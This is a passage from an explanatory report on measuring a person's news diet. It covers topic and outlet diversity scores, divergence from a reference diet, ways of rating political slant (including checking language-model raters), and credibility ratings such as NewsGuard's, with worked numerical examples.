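| Owner | 70, 20, 10 | 2.2 |
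| Viewpoint on a tax reform (30 political articles) | 24, 6 | 1.6 |
| Country of the outlet | 90, 10 | 1.4 |

The choice of category matters far more here than the choice between entropy and the Simpson index. This reader's diet is fairly varied by topic but narrow by viewpoint. Viewpoint also applies to only some of the articles, and not, for example, to match reports.

Outlet counts are especially doubtful when several outlets carry the same story from a news agency such as Reuters or Kyodo. Suppose half the articles the reader opened at each outlet were agency copy. An assessor who classifies articles by the newsroom that wrote them would count 50 from the agency and 20, 15, 10 and 5 from the four outlets. The entropy version would rise slightly, from 3.6 to 3.8, because the agency counts as a fifth source, while the Simpson version would fall from 3.3 to 3.1. If the agency had written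 80 of the 100 articles, the entropy version would drop to 2.1.

Software can help to find such duplicates. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) groups articles about the same event by comparing their wording within a moving three-day window. Four reports of one earthquake would then count as one story. But this method would also group reports from two newsrooms that investigated the earthquake independently, so an assessor looking for agency copy would need a stricter test, such as near-identical sentences.

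A person's reading can cover more topics without drawing on more publishers. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2024 experiment with 37,561 readers who used the search function on the *Washington Post*'s website. One group got ordinary search results. The other also got an AI-written answer above them, citing up to five *Post* articles. The effective number of topics per reader was 4.58 in the first group and 5.55 in the second. The effective number of publishers was 1 for everybody, because all the articles came from the *Post*. Lee and colleagues warn that on services such as Google's AI Overviews, which draw on many publishers, readers could see more topics while the sources remain concentrated among a few publishers.

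The result also depends on counting the AI answers as part of readers' diets. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated individual diets were. Among readers who had both articles and answers, the effective number was 3.81 for articles alone and 5.48 with the answers included. They assigned topics to each answer from the articles it cited, not from its text, so the higher figure may include topics that the answer hardly mentioned.

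### Narrowing within a topic

An assessor who has chosen to measure topics still has to decide how broad a topic should be. For example, a reader might divide their reading equally among five topics. In January, they read equally about four subtopics in each topic, such as baseball, football, tennis and sumo within sport. By June, they read about only one subtopic in each, so all their sports reading is about baseball. The effective number of topics is 5 in both months, but the effective number of subtopics falls from 20 to 5.

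The entropy version lets an assessor separate the two levels exactly. The effective number of subtopics equals the effective number of topics multiplied by the average effective number of subtopics within a topic. In this example, that is 5 × 4 = 20 in January and 5 × 1 = 5 in June. Jost derives the same rule for species, where a region's total diversity is the diversity between sites multiplied by the average diversity within them.

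It is less clear whether recommendation systems often cause this kind of hidden narrowing. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites work on "deep filter bubbles", in which variety across broad categories can mask convergence in the subcategories. ("Information cocoon" is a common term, especially in Chinese research, for a narrowed diet, whatever the cause.) Yang, Sun and colleagues also had language models play shoppers who repeatedly received product recommendations, and retrained the recommendation systems on the simulated choices for 15 rounds. Entropy fell in most cases. But when a system called OneRec recommended toys, entropy ended below its starting value in broader categories and stayed about 50% above it in the finest ones, which is the opposite of a deep filter bubble. Each list had only five products, so one item could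 shift the result considerably, and results for toys may not apply to news.

Wang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, used simulated clicks to test seven news recommendation systems on data from Microsoft News and a Norwegian newspaper. They found that the narrowing was clearer in broad categories than in subcategories. With one system, a list of 20 recommended Microsoft News articles covered about 5 categories on average but nearly 10 subcategories. Part of this difference arises because splitting a category can raise the count but never lower it, so a list tends to look more varied at the finer level. To find out where the narrowing is worse, an assessor has to compare diversity at each level with its own earlier value, as Yang and colleagues did.

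These studies give an assessor no reason to assume that either level will reveal the other. The assessment needs to measure both.

### Divergence from a reference diet

Two people can have identical diversity scores and hardly any reading in common. Suppose the average user reads the same four outlets as our reader but in the reverse proportions: 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Both diets have 3.6 effective outlets. To measure the difference between them, the assessor needs a divergence, which compares the two diets' shares outlet by outlet.

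The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the best known:

KL(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

P is the reader's diet and Q is the reference diet. For each outlet, the assessor divides the reader's share by the reference share, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the reader's share. The sum over all outlets is 0 for identical diets and 0.66 for the mirror-image diets.

Swapping P and Q in this formula can change the answer, and a single article from an outlet that the average user never reads makes the answer infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. The assessor averages the two diets, which gives 25% for each outlet in this example, then calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each diet from that average and takes the mean of the two results. The Jensen-Shannon divergence always lies between 0 (identical diets) and 1 (no outlets in common), and here it is 0.15.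 Vrijenhoek and colleagues use its square root, which has the mathematical properties of a distance and would be 0.39 here.

Divergence is the measure closest to what Toriumi and Yamamoto have in mind for showing a person's position in the information space. The visualiser from Toriumi's laboratory similarly compares a Twitter timeline with Twitter as a whole.

An earlier study, *Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2015), also compared Twitter users' diets with a reference diet, in this case the print edition of the *New York Times* over three days. It sorted tweets into 18 topics and examined everything that 500 randomly chosen users received in December 2014 from the accounts they followed. This measured exposure, since there was no data on which tweets the users read. For 80% of the users, more than half of the diet came from one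 or two topics, and the 12 smallest topics made up a smaller share than in the newspaper. The project also put a public tool online for people to check their own diets.

This imbalance is not much greater than that of the newspapers in the study. The two largest topics made up 44% of the *New York Times*, 51% of the *Washington Post* and 63% of *The Economist*. By the same test, a person who read all of *The Economist* and nothing else would be in the unbalanced 80%. The topic labels were also rough, as crowd workers judged the assigned topic relevant for only 59% of popular hashtags and 50% of randomly chosen ones.

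In a separate analysis, Kulshrestha and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far Twitter's recommendations differed from what a user already received. They set up 15 test accounts that followed the same people as 15 real users. The divergence ranged from 0.043, almost a match, to 0.893. Recommendations generally contained less of each account's three main topics, so they made the combined diet more balanced. That finding applies to Twitter's system in 2014, which relied heavily on what was popular among a user's contacts.

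*RADio* extends divergence to recommendation lists, where position matters because people are less likely to look at items further down. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give the top item a weight of 1, the next 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. If an app shows one political story followed by three sports stories, politics makes up 25% of the list but 48% of the weighted exposure. The framework then applies the same divergence to five comparisons:

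| Measure | What it compares | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics and reading difficulty | The user's own reading history |
| Fragmentation | News events | Other users' recommendations |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | All available articles |
| Representation | Political actors mentioned | All available articles |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority voices | All available articles |

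The right-hand column is the most useful for an assessment. Comparing a person's diet with their own history shows whether it is changing, comparing it with other users' diets shows how much they have in common, and comparing it with all available articles shows what someone or something has filtered out. A single "bias" score could mean any of these unless the reference diet is stated.

The formulas are more precise than the labels they work on. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the framework on Microsoft News data. Lacking a better method, they counted someone as a minority voice if the software identified a name as a person's but could not link it to a Wikipedia page, and they acknowledge that their labelling was an imperfect approximation. They also note that the divergence ignores relations between categories, so swapping one left-wing party for another counts as much as swapping it for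 a far-right one. Rao-Stirling diversity can account for these relations, but it doesn't compare a diet with a reference.

A high divergence is neither good nor bad in itself. In the Microsoft News test, picking articles at random produced the highest divergence on every measure. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses the same framework without the weighting for position, likewise states that its scores have no inherent interpretation as "good" or "bad". Which kinds of diversity are desirable is a question of values, and theories of democracy differ on it.

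### Why one score is not enough

*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) observes that many diversity measures are single numbers that only partly address the problems of recommending news. Researchers increasingly report several measures. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for such research, includes the five *RADio* measures alongside older ones.

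Wang and colleagues show what a single score can hide. They measured information cocoons with five indicators:

- the number of topic categories in a user's recommendations;
- the entropy of those categories;
- the click repeat rate, which is the share of clicks on categories the user had clicked on before;
- network density, which is how tightly groups of users cluster around the same articles;
- community openness, which compares the links between such groups with the links inside them.

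They then tried five ways of making the recommendations more diverse, and some improved one indicator but worsened another. On the Norwegian data, giving more weight to readers' long-term interests raised entropy by 4% but cut community openness by 20%. (The accompanying text says this method consistently improved openness, which is inconsistent with the figures.) Penalising similar articles raised entropy by 2% and cut openness by 9%. In both cases, individual lists became slightly more varied while the groups of readers became more closed, so an assessor who tracked only entropy would have reported an improvement.

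The network indicators, like any figure that pools a whole audience, describe groups of users, so an assessor can't calculate them from one person's records. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports such pooled figures from a trial with about 56,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, half of whom got a partly personalised front page. The trial measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all sections of the paper get equal attention and approaches 1 when a single section gets nearly all of it. (This is a different measure from the Gini-Simpson index.) The coefficient for articles shown was 0.615 with personalisation and 0.650 without it, and for clicks it was 0.542 and 0.552, so attention was slightly more evenly spread in the personalised group.

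However, Holzleitner and colleagues pooled all the readers in each group before calculating these figures. If five people each read only about a different topic, their pooled diet covers five topics equally, while each person's diet covers one. Personalisation could therefore make a newspaper's audience look more diverse even as each reader's diet narrows. In the *Washington Post* experiment, the effective number of topics without AI answers was 44 for the whole audience but fewer than 5 for the average reader.

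Diversity scores also don't show how easily a person could get a different diet. *PersonaAct* (2026) distinguishes the breadth of a filter bubble, meaning the variety of categories a user sees, from its depth, meaning how hard it is to escape. It tested simulated users on three Chinese video platforms and found that the number of categories in each run of 50 videos fell as they kept watching. One user's escape scores were 0.27 on Bilibili and 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The other user's scores were much closer together, at 0.34 on Bilibili and 0.29 on Douyin.

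An assessor could combine breadth, depth, ownership, topics and the other measures into a single score, but would have to decide how much weight to give each. If a reader gains two outlets and loses one viewpoint, the weights alone determine whether the score rises or falls.

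## Measuring political slant

Diversity scores measure how widely a person's reading is spread, but not its political slant. Someone who divides their reading equally among eight conservative newspapers has eight effective outlets, and so does someone who divides it equally among four conservative and four liberal ones. To tell these readers apart, an assessor has to rate the slant of each outlet or article, usually on a left-to-right scale. Researchers and companies base these ratings on who shares the material, a panel's judgement, or the text itself. These methods measure different things and can rate the same newspaper differently.

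### Slant from the audience

The audience method needs a large group of people with known politics and a record of what they share. In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic applied it to 500 websites that focused on hard news, using data on the stories shared by Facebook users who called themselves liberal or conservative in their profiles. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2020) explains that a site scored +1 if almost only conservatives shared it and −1 if almost only liberals did.

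In 2018, Robertson and colleagues made a longer list of 19,022 sites, scored by the sharing habits of Twitter users whose accounts matched American voter registration records. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.96 between these scores and the most widely used alternative, so scores from the two platforms rank websites in much the same order.

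A simple version of the calculation is:

slant = (r − d) ÷ (r + d)

A site's score is (r − d) ÷ (r + d), where r is the percentage of Republicans in the panel who shared the site and d is the percentage of Democrats who did. Suppose the panel has 5,000 Republicans and 10,000 Democrats, and 300 of each shared a site. That is 6% of the Republicans and 3% of the Democrats, so the score is (6 − 3) ÷ (6 + 3) = 0.33. With raw counts the score would be 0, and the site would look neutral only because the panel has twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

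Not every study makes this correction, so zero doesn't always mean the same thing. In *Curation Bubbles* (2025), Green, McCabe and colleagues averaged the estimated partisanship of the Twitter users who shared each link. Twitter's users leaned Democratic, with a platform-wide average of −0.39, so the *Wall Street Journal*'s score of −0.34 looks left of centre but is slightly to the right of the Twitter average. Studies also use different scales. *Political Discourse on Social Media* (2018) uses a version of the 2015 Facebook scores that runs from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). A score of 0.2 is strongly liberal on that scale but mildly conservative on the −1 to +1 scale.

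*Political Discourse on Social Media* also interprets a score near 1 as a sign that a site has a conservative "bent in their coverage". The data do not support that interpretation. A local paper in a conservative county will have a mostly conservative audience even if it mostly publishes news agency reports and school news. Green and colleagues point out that if Republicans avoid the *New York Times* because they regard it as left-leaning, it will have a left-leaning audience whatever it publishes. Some people also share articles to denounce them.

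The method is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to judge the content, which explains its popularity with researchers. But even the long list had scores for only 2,584 (21.7%) of the 11,902 news sites in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, so a person's small or specialised sources may drop out of the calculation.

### Slant from a panel of raters

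AllSides, an American company, rates outlets by having people judge their content. In its main procedure, six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right look at an outlet's homepage, headlines and articles, going back up to six months. They discuss what they find, and then each rates the outlet from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). Outlets between −0.99 and +0.99 count as Center, and those from −1.00 to −2.99 as Lean Left.

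According to its *Editorial Philosophy*, AllSides averages the reviewers' scores within each of three political groups, then averages the three results. Suppose four left-leaning reviewers give an outlet 0, one centrist gives it −1, and two right-leaning reviewers give it −2.5. The group averages are 0, −1 and −2.5, and their average is −1.17, or Lean Left. A plain average of all seven scores would be −0.86, or Center. The panel can agree on a different rating if its members think the calculated one misrepresents the outlet.

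AllSides supplements these reviews with blind surveys, in which ordinary Americans rate articles with the outlet's name and branding removed. It says it aims to capture the average judgement of all Americans, so the rating measures perceived slant in one country at one time. AllSides notes that a liberal group might rate an outlet as Center because it matches their own views, even if Americans on average consider it Left.

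Both perceptions and ratings can change. AllSides' *Google News Bias 2026* (2026) records that the company moved both the Associated Press and *The Guardian* from Lean Left to Left in 2024. If each category counts as its midpoint, the average for a person who gets half their news from the Associated Press and half from outlets rated 0 would have gone from −1.0 to −2.25 without any change in what they read.

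Ad Fontes Media, another American company, rates individual articles first. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Von Wald and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. One left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst each read the article and score it from −42 to +42. They consider the political positions it advocates, the language it uses for opponents and issues, and what it leaves out. If the three scores lie within eight points of each other, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article and may revise their scores. If the scores are still too far apart, the article goes to another panel. An outlet needs at least 15 rated articles before the company treats it as fully rated.

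Ad Fontes calculates an outlet's score as a weighted average in which more biased articles count for more, and it keeps the exact weights secret. An outlet with eight news reports at 0 and two opinion pieces at +20 would have a plain average of +4, but its score would be +8.6 if each opinion piece counted three times. The extra weight has a rationale, because opinion pieces often make up a larger share of what people read than of what an outlet publishes. The company also picks prominent articles for its samples. But for a subscriber who reads only the news reports in this example, the right score is 0.

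Otero and colleagues define the positions on the scale by what American elected officials currently advocate. For example, the border between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" on each side follows the median leaders of the two main parties. If a party changes its positions, an outlet's score can change even if its coverage stays the same. To compare a person's information diet over ten years, an assessor would have to rescore the old articles on one fixed scale.

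### Slant from the text

Text methods estimate slant from an article's wording. Older ones count phrases that one party's politicians use more than the other's, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the same American tax. Others train software on articles that people have labelled. Language models need less preparation, because an assessor can give one an article, describe the scale and ask for a rating.

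The University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector uses language models to classify the coverage of major American publishers, down to single articles and sentences. The slant it measures can vary by topic within an outlet. Media Bias Detector's *Understanding Media Bias*, which covers January to June 2024, found mostly left-leaning coverage at *The Guardian* and *Huffington Post*, but more neutral coverage of crime and foreign policy. For ordinary readers, AllSides (2026) offers an AI checker that rates a single article when the user taps a button.

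A single article can't show what an outlet chose not to cover. A newspaper could report every crime by an immigrant in neutral language and ignore similar crimes by anyone else. Each article would pass a check for slanted language, even though the selection of stories was slanted. Ad Fontes tries to catch this by sampling different outlets on the same day, so that its analysts can see which stories are missing.

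The *Wall Street Journal* shows how far the methods can diverge:

| Method | Source | Result for the *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Green and colleagues, Twitter, 2017–2018 | −0.34, close to the Twitter average of −0.39 |
| Panel | Otero and colleagues | Skews right, largely because of its opinion section |
| Text | Media Bias Detector, early 2024 | Mostly neutral articles |

The periods differ, but the results probably disagree mainly because the paper has fairly neutral news pages and a conservative opinion section. Ad Fontes gives the opinion pieces extra weight, while news reports dominate a count of articles. Whether an assessment finds that a *Wall Street Journal* reader's diet leans right therefore depends partly on the method used.

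### From article scores to a personal score

The usual way to score a person is to average the scores of everything they read. If sᵢ is the slant of item i and the person read n items, then:

personal slant = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Balancer, the browser extension by Munson and colleagues, did this with site scores. They took scores from three lists, based on which political sites linked to a source, who visited it, and how users of the link-sharing site Digg voted. They put the scores on a scale from −1 to +1 and averaged them for sites on more than one list. On this scale, unlike the others in this section, positive numbers are liberal. Fox News scored −0.77, CNN −0.01 and the liberal site Think Progress 0.89. The scores date from 2012 or earlier, and Think Progress has since closed, but the same method works with newer scores.

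Compare four people who each made 20 visits:

| Visits | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Liberal / centre / conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 CNN | −0.01 | 0 | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| 10 Fox News, 10 Think Progress | 0.06 | 0.83 | 50% / 0% / 50% |
| 10 CNN, 5 Fox News, 5 Think Progress | 0.03 | 0.59 | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 20 Fox News | −0.77 | 0 | 0% / 0% / 100% |

The first three people would all be labelled "balanced", even though the CNN reader has seen no strongly partisan sites and the second person has seen only those. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, distinguishes these diets. It can't replace the average, because the CNN reader and the Fox reader both have a standard deviation of 0. A report therefore needs either both figures or the percentages in the last column, which are easier for most people to read.

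In *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I*, Gillani, Yuan and colleagues (2018) similarly measured political lean and mix separately. They used the 2015 Facebook site scores to measure the lean of the links that Twitter users shared. They used Shannon entropy to measure the mix of accounts those users followed, with an even mix of left and right getting the highest score. Entropy alone would give the same score of 0 to someone who followed only conservatives and someone who followed only liberals.

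Even an average and a spread can mislead if they include non-political reading. If the second person in the table visits Fox only for football results, all their political reading comes from Think Progress, and their political slant is 0.89, not 0.06. An assessor has to remove the non-political items first, and can't do that from a list of site names alone.

A person's score also depends on how the sites are weighted. *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption* (2021) computes each participant's leaning as a weighted average of site scores. If the second person in the table spends one minute on each Fox visit and five on each Think Progress visit, weighting by time raises their score from 0.06 to 0.61.

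An average can also improve without any contact with the other side. If the Fox reader adds 20 CNN visits, their score moves from −0.77 to −0.39, though they still haven't opened a liberal site.

### When a site's score misjudges the article

Balancer gave every page on a site the same score, as most studies do. This domain-level scoring works well only if a site's articles resemble each other politically. Green and colleagues tested whether they do, using 369,675 political links that a panel of 1.6 million American Twitter accounts shared from 718 sites in 2017 and 2018. They also analysed 214,995 political links on Facebook, from 780 sites, with counts of views, clicks, reactions and shares.

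Green and colleagues scored each story by who shared it and compared that score with its site's score. If every story drew on the same audience, story scores would differ from the site's score only by chance, and by less for stories with more shares. The *New York Times* scored −0.59 on Twitter, so 99% of its stories with 175 shares would be expected to score between −0.70 and −0.47. A *Times* editorial denouncing the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, had 175 shares and scored +0.25, so it clearly reached a different audience. To exclude trivial differences, they widened the range by 0.1 on each side before calling a story atypical.

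By that test, only 5% of *New York Times* stories were atypical. The proportion was much higher at sites with scores near zero, such as Mediaite and the *New York Post*. A site can have an extreme average only if nearly all its stories appeal to one side, but an average of zero can come from ten stories at 0 or from five at −0.8 and five at +0.8. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the ten stories with the most Republican audiences were largely conservative opinion pieces, while the ten with the most Democratic audiences were all news reports that were good for Democrats or bad for Republicans.

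Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers also judged whether 1,000 of the stories would appeal more to Democrats or to Republicans. Their judgements correlated at 0.75 with the story scores and 0.55 with the site scores. The gap would probably be smaller for the stories people ordinarily read, because Green and colleagues deliberately picked more stories whose two scores disagreed. The judges rated appeal, which is not the same as slant, since a neutral report of a Democratic victory appeals to Democrats.

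The measured slant of what people share depends on whether researchers score whole sites or individual stories. Among users who were unlikely to be Democrats, on average 28% of political sharing was to the right of 0 by site scores, and 1.5% was to the right of 0.5. By story scores, the figures were 39.1% and 7.3%. A conservative who shares only the conservative articles from moderate papers looks moderate by site scores but not by story scores. *Unbundling and Abundance*, a Crooked Timber blog post, describes the same effect in an earlier Facebook study, where the "healthy middle" of the distribution disappears when researchers score individual items.

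On Facebook, what people viewed was less extreme than what they shared, but site scores still understated how partisan it was. The problem may be smaller for someone who goes directly to a newspaper's homepage, since nobody has preselected the articles for them. Green and colleagues accept that the two kinds of score may give similar results outside social media.

Story scores need a lot of data, however. The Twitter analysis left out links with fewer than ten shares, and even at 75 shares the margin of error for a *New York Times* story was about ±0.17. A local article that six people shared can't get a useful audience score. One partial remedy is to rate a newspaper's news and opinion sections separately, which AllSides' *Media Bias* says the company does in some cases. Another is to have software rate the text of each article.

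### Checking an automatic rater

Ad Fontes trained a model on more than 70,000 items that its analysts had rated, and the model now scores over 120,000 articles a day. Otero and colleagues report that its scores differ from human ratings by about four points on average, on an 84-point scale. They consider this quite accurate, because the standard deviation between human analysts is about three points. But the model rates new articles from outlets that Ad Fontes has already rated, so the result is little evidence of how accurate it would be on unfamiliar outlets.

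For a personal score, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 articles shrinks them by a factor of ten, from four points to 0.4. But averaging doesn't reduce a consistent lean. If a language model places every article three points too far to the right, every reader's score shifts right by the same amount.

Correlation can't detect a constant lean in a model's ratings. Suppose people rate three articles −10, 0 and +10, and a model rates them −7, +3 and +13. The correlation is 1, although every model rating is three points too high. An assessor therefore has to compare the model's ratings directly with those of human raters from both sides. It also makes sense to remove the outlet's name from the text, as AllSides does in its blind surveys. A language model may have learned from its training data that Fox News is conservative,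 and could rate the outlet's reputation instead of the article.

People also have to accept the ratings. For *HearHere*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 94 people spend three days using a website that labelled political news with a stance predicted by a purpose-built AI model. Participants were generally open to the model's results, but those with strong political interests and positions were more resistant.

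### The limits of a single left-right axis

Very different articles can score near zero. Otero and colleagues list articles that argue for a centrist position, articles that balance partisan positions against each other, and articles that state facts with little comment. Some outlets score near zero because their politics don't fit the scale. In the Twitter data, the Russian state outlet RT had an audience score near zero, but that doesn't make it a neutral source.

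AllSides' editor in chief, Henry Brechter, calls the company's own system "too confined to the left/right binary" in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Bias Busters* (2025). The company is developing an AI tool that would set out more positions on an issue, perhaps up to ten.

The audience formula handles only two camps. In a country with five large parties, an assessor has to combine them into two blocs or report each party's share of an outlet's audience. Combining parties into blocs hides differences between issues. A newspaper that wants higher welfare spending and much less immigration might score −0.8 on economics and +0.8 on immigration. Its average would be 0, the same as that of a paper with no strong views on either issue.

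A single scale can still partly capture political slant outside the United States. *Reaching the bubble may not be enough* (2021) placed Twitter users in Brazil and Canada on one scale and compared their positions with those of the websites they retweeted. The correlation was 0.83 in Brazil and 0.70 in Canada. It was higher in Brazil even though Brazil has many more parties, so the number of parties alone doesn't determine how well a single scale works.

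American ratings are a poor basis for an assessment in Japan. A Japanese newspaper that supports universal public health insurance might look left-leaning on a scale defined by American politicians, but the main Japanese parties all accept that system. Left and right in Japan have long differed at least as much over the constitution and the armed forces as over economics. Japanese assessors would need their own raters, and would do better to report positions on individual issues, such as constitutional revision, nuclear power and the consumption tax. The echo-chamber visualiser from Toriumi's laboratory compares Twitter communities, so it does not need a left-right scale.

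### How Ground News computes a personal report

Ground News, a Canadian news aggregator, sells a personal report called My News Bias, which starts from ratings of outlets. According to Ground News' *Methodology*, each outlet's rating is the average of those from AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check, or of whichever are available. The result places the whole outlet in one of seven categories from Far Left to Far Right, in the context of American politics.

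The average combines different kinds of measurement, such as AllSides' perceived slant and Ad Fontes' weighted article scores. It also depends on which companies have rated the outlet. Suppose that, on a common scale, two companies rate an outlet −1 and the third rates it −3. The average is −1.67, but without the third rating it would be −1.

The report then groups the user's sources by category. In Ground News' sample *My News Bias* report, 53% of the sources the user visited on controversial topics are from the centre, 28% from the left and 18% from the right. The sample also shows which category the user selected articles from most often. This breakdown is better than a single average, which could make someone who reads both extremes look like someone who reads the centre.

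The percentages are shares of sources, though, and the shares of articles could be very different. Someone who reads 50 articles from one left-leaning outlet and one each from a centrist and a right-leaning outlet has an even split by source, but 96% of the articles they read come from the left-leaning outlet.

The categories can also surprise people. CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025) found that Ground News counted the Associated Press as left-leaning, so a person who reads mainly its reports would appear to lean left. According to Ground News' *FAQ*, users who disagree with a rating can change it for their own account. If those changes carry over into users' reports, two people who read the same articles could get different results.

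The sample report describes what the user chose while browsing stories on Ground News. The service displays left, centre and right coverage of each story together, so people may well choose more varied sources there than elsewhere.

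## Measuring the credibility of sources

By most measures of slant, a reader who splits their time between a left-wing site and a right-wing site has a balanced diet, even if both sites invent stories. To detect this problem, an assessor needs to rate source credibility, meaning how reliable each outlet is judged to be. Few assessors could rate thousands of outlets themselves, so they would probably use a specialist organisation's ratings and accept its criteria and the gaps in its coverage.

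### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard, the American company that Toriumi and Yamamoto cite as an example of content labelling, employs journalists to check whole websites against nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives them these weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
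| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

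NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. If a criterion doesn't apply, the site gets the points, so a site without advertisements gets the 7.5 points for labelling them. NewsGuard accepts that all-or-nothing scoring makes some scores less precise, but considers partial points unworkable across thousands of sites.

One NewsGuard analyst assesses the site and drafts an explanation. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment and prints any reply. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the result. NewsGuard calls sites with 60 to 74 points "Credible with Exceptions" and sites below 60 "unreliable". Its browser extension used to show a green mark at 60 or above and a red one below, but now shows the score, as NewsGuard's *Note to Users* explains.

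The line at 60 can produce odd results. A site that fails the two heaviest criteria and passes the other seven scores exactly 60, so it counts as credible with exceptions even though NewsGuard thinks its visitors risk being significantly misled. Such a site may well fail on corrections too, which would lower its score to 47.5. A site that publishes nothing false scores only 50 if it fails all four transparency criteria, publishes no corrections and mixes news with opinion.

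### Why a score is not the chance that an article is true

A site's score describes its publisher's practices, so a score of 75 does not mean that 75% of its articles are accurate. A quarter of the points are for transparency about owners, advertising, editors and authors. An outlet could gain 7.5 points by adding a page about its owner, without changing its reporting.

To pass NewsGuard's corrections criterion, an established site normally has to have published at least one correction in the past year. An outlet with a perfect score has therefore usually made mistakes and admitted them, and one that made no mistakes could fail the criterion. NewsGuard acknowledges that some highly professional sites score 95 out of 100 because they don't name their reporters, which would put the reporters in danger.

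Credibility ratings are a reasonable guide to which site deserves more trust when a reader knows nothing else. They can't show whether a particular article is true, because a low-scoring site can still carry an accurate news agency report and a high-scoring one can get a story badly wrong.

### Media Bias/Fact Check and fact-check counts

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), another American rating service, sorts outlets into high, medium and low credibility. According to *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), the tiers depend on factual accuracy, bias, and traffic or longevity. In an assessment that already reports slant, a strongly partisan outlet would therefore count against the reader twice. Rewarding traffic or age also puts new and small outlets at a disadvantage. An assessor would do better to use MBFC's separate label for factual reporting, as *News Credibility Assessment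 by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) does.

Another option is to count how many of an outlet's stories fact-checkers have found false. This comes closer to measuring truth, but a raw count penalises large outlets. Suppose fact-checkers have found 20 false stories among the 10,000 that one outlet published, and 4 among another's 200. The first outlet has five times as many false stories, but its rate is 0.2%, compared with 2% for the second. Even the rates are comparable only if fact-checkers examined both outlets equally closely, which is unlikely because they tend to pick claims that are already spreading.

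NewsGuard's FAQ describes a database of individual false claims, "False Claim Fingerprints", in addition to the site scores. An assessor could use the scores to rate the outlets and the database to look for known falsehoods in what the person read.

### Two personal scores that can disagree

There are two obvious ways to turn outlet ratings into a score for a person. One is to average the ratings over all their visits, and the other is to calculate the share of visits that went to outlets below a line, such as NewsGuard's 60. Here are two invented readers with 100 visits each:

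| Reader | Visits | Average rating | Share below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 to an outlet rated 65 | 65 | 0% |
| B | 80 to an outlet rated 100, 20 to one rated 20 | 84 | 20% |

Reader B has the healthier diet by the average but the less healthy one by the share. The average measures the typical credibility of a person's sources, while the share measures how much of their reading comes from outlets the rater considers unreliable. An assessor mainly worried about false news has more reason to use the share.

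The share below 60 is very sensitive to small rating changes near that threshold. If reader A's outlet stopped disclosing its owner, its rating would fall from 65 to 57.5. A's average would drop by the same 7.5 points, but the share below 60 would jump from 0% to 100%.

Both scores also improve if a person reads more from reliable outlets without reading less from unreliable ones. If B makes another 80 visits to the outlet rated 100, the average rises to 91 and the share falls to 11%, though B still visits the unreliable outlet 20 times. A report should therefore also give the number of visits to unreliable outlets, preferably with the outlets' names. The person may have a good reason for these visits, such as a job that involves checking rumours.

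### Sources without a rating

NewsGuard advertises that it rates all the news websites that account for 95% of online engagement. That figure measures the public's engagement with news websites, so the ratings could cover far less of one person's diet. If someone follows a small local site and a few video creators, NewsGuard might rate hardly any of their sources. It also gives no score to satire sites or to platforms that mainly host unvetted material from users. It describes these platforms in words, but a description of a whole platform can't distinguish a careful science presenter from a conspiracy theorist who posts on the same one.

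Suppose a person's record has 100 items. Rated outlets supplied 50 of them, 45 from an outlet with a score of 90 and 5 from one with a score of 30. The other 50 came from creators, a village news site and a chatbot. The result depends heavily on what the assessor does with those 50:

| Treatment of the unrated items | Average rating | Share below 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 84 | 10% |
| Count them all as 100 | 92 | 5% |
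| Count them all as 0 | 42 | 55% |

Assessments usually leave out unrated sources. This assumes that the unrated half of the diet is about as credible as the rated half, which nobody has checked. Leaving them out can also raise the score when the diet gets worse. If this person replaces the five visits to the outlet rated 30 with five videos by an unrated creator who repeats the same false stories, the average rises from 84 to 90 and the share of rated visits below 60 falls to zero.

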